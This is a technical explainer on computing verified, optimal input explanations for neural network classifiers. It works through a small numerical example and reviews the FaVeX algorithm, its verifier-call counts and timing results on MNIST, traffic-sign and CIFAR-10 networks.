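Counterexamples can also show which inputs a decision depends on. A robust explanation of a classification is a set of inputs that, if held fixed, guarantee the same class even if the others each change by up to ε. The explanation is optimal if, for each input in it, freeing that input as well would allow a counterexample. Showing that an explanation is robust and optimal therefore takes a proof that changing the inputs outside it cannot alter the class, plus a counterexample for each input in it.

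The standard procedure frees the inputs one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether the class can change. If it can, the procedure resets that input to its original value and adds it to the explanation. Otherwise, the input stays free.

In the running example with three inputs at (0.9, 0.9, 0.7), each input can move by up to 0.25. The shortfalls are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and a violation requires their sum to be less than 0.2. Freeing the first input can lower the sum from 0.5 to 0.4, and freeing the second can lower it to 0.3, so both stay free. Freeing the third as well can lower it to 0.05, which is a violation, so the explanation is the third input alone. If the procedure starts with the third input instead, it can lower the sum only to 0.25, so the third stays free. Freeing either of the other two as well then allows a violation, so the explanation consists of the first and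 second inputs. Both explanations are optimal, but the order in which the procedure tries the inputs determines which one it finds and how large it is.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) speed this up with FaVeX, an algorithm that tries attacks before branch and bound. It first runs a short PGD attack on all the free inputs. If that fails, it takes the most promising point from the previous step and varies only the newly freed input. In the first order above, that point would ideally be (1, 1, 0.7), where the output is 0.2. With the first two inputs held at 1, any value of the third above 0.8 gives a counterexample, which is 30% of its range. In the full three-dimensional box, counterexamples make up only 0.9%. FaVeX runs 128 of these restricted searches at once, including one from each end of the range, and uses branch and bound only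 if they all fail.

A counterexample that barely changes the class shows that an input matters just as well as a severe one does, so there is no reason to spend extra computation searching for the most severe one.

### How many verifier calls an explanation takes

Freeing inputs one at a time takes one call per input, or 784 for a digit image. (A call here includes the quick attacks, so not every call reaches branch and bound.) Another method frees a whole batch at once and halves it if the proof fails. This takes about 20 calls if only one of the 784 pixels belongs in the explanation, but 1,567 if all of them do, about twice as many as going one by one. FaVeX starts by halving and switches permanently to single inputs once an input fails on its own. It sorts the inputs beforehand so that those most likely to stay free come first. If the first such failure comes after 700 pixels, this takes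 roughly 100 calls.

The table gives the average time per image in seconds. The third column gives times for halving with the restricted attack added and, where the verifier branches, with earlier splits reused.

| Network and images | One by one | Halving | Halving with attack | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons, MNIST | 183 | 65 | 26 | 21 |
| 20 neurons, traffic signs | 518 | 345 | 56 | 26 |
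| 100 neurons, CIFAR-10 | 468 | 198 | 25 | 14 |
| 25,000 neurons, MNIST | 1,165 | 1,027 | 728 | 613 |
| 25,000 neurons, CIFAR-10 | 1,288 | 1,367 | 1,334 | 1,151 |
| 230,000 neurons, MNIST | 7,980 | 9,165 | 5,407 | 4,447 |
| 230,000 neurons, CIFAR-10 | 6,869 | 8,284 | 8,305 | 6,533 |

FaVeX's gains are large on the small networks, but on the large ones it saves only 5% to 11% on CIFAR-10 compared with checking pixels one by one. Explanations for the large networks contain hundreds of pixels, so halving mostly wastes calls. The averages for the largest network come from just three images per dataset.

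On the large networks, the verifier often times out while testing an input. The standard procedure then treats that input as part of the explanation and fixes it again. For the largest network on MNIST, this took four hours per image and produced an explanation of 452 pixels, with no counterexample to show that any of them mattered. De Palma and colleagues instead let the undecided inputs keep varying, so later searches can change them too. The explanation was about the same size, at 457 pixels, but 207 of them had a counterexample, and the time fell to 74 minutes. The restricted attack accounts for a good part of this improvement. Adding it to halving raised the number of pixels with a counterexample from 151 to 196 and cut the time by 41%.

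All the MNIST rows involve the same 784 inputs, yet the time with FaVeX rises from 21 seconds to 74 minutes. Network size isn't the only cause, because the permitted changes are wider for the larger networks and the treatment of timeouts differs. The number of inputs mainly determines how many calls an explanation needs, but on these networks the time per call had a greater effect on the total time.
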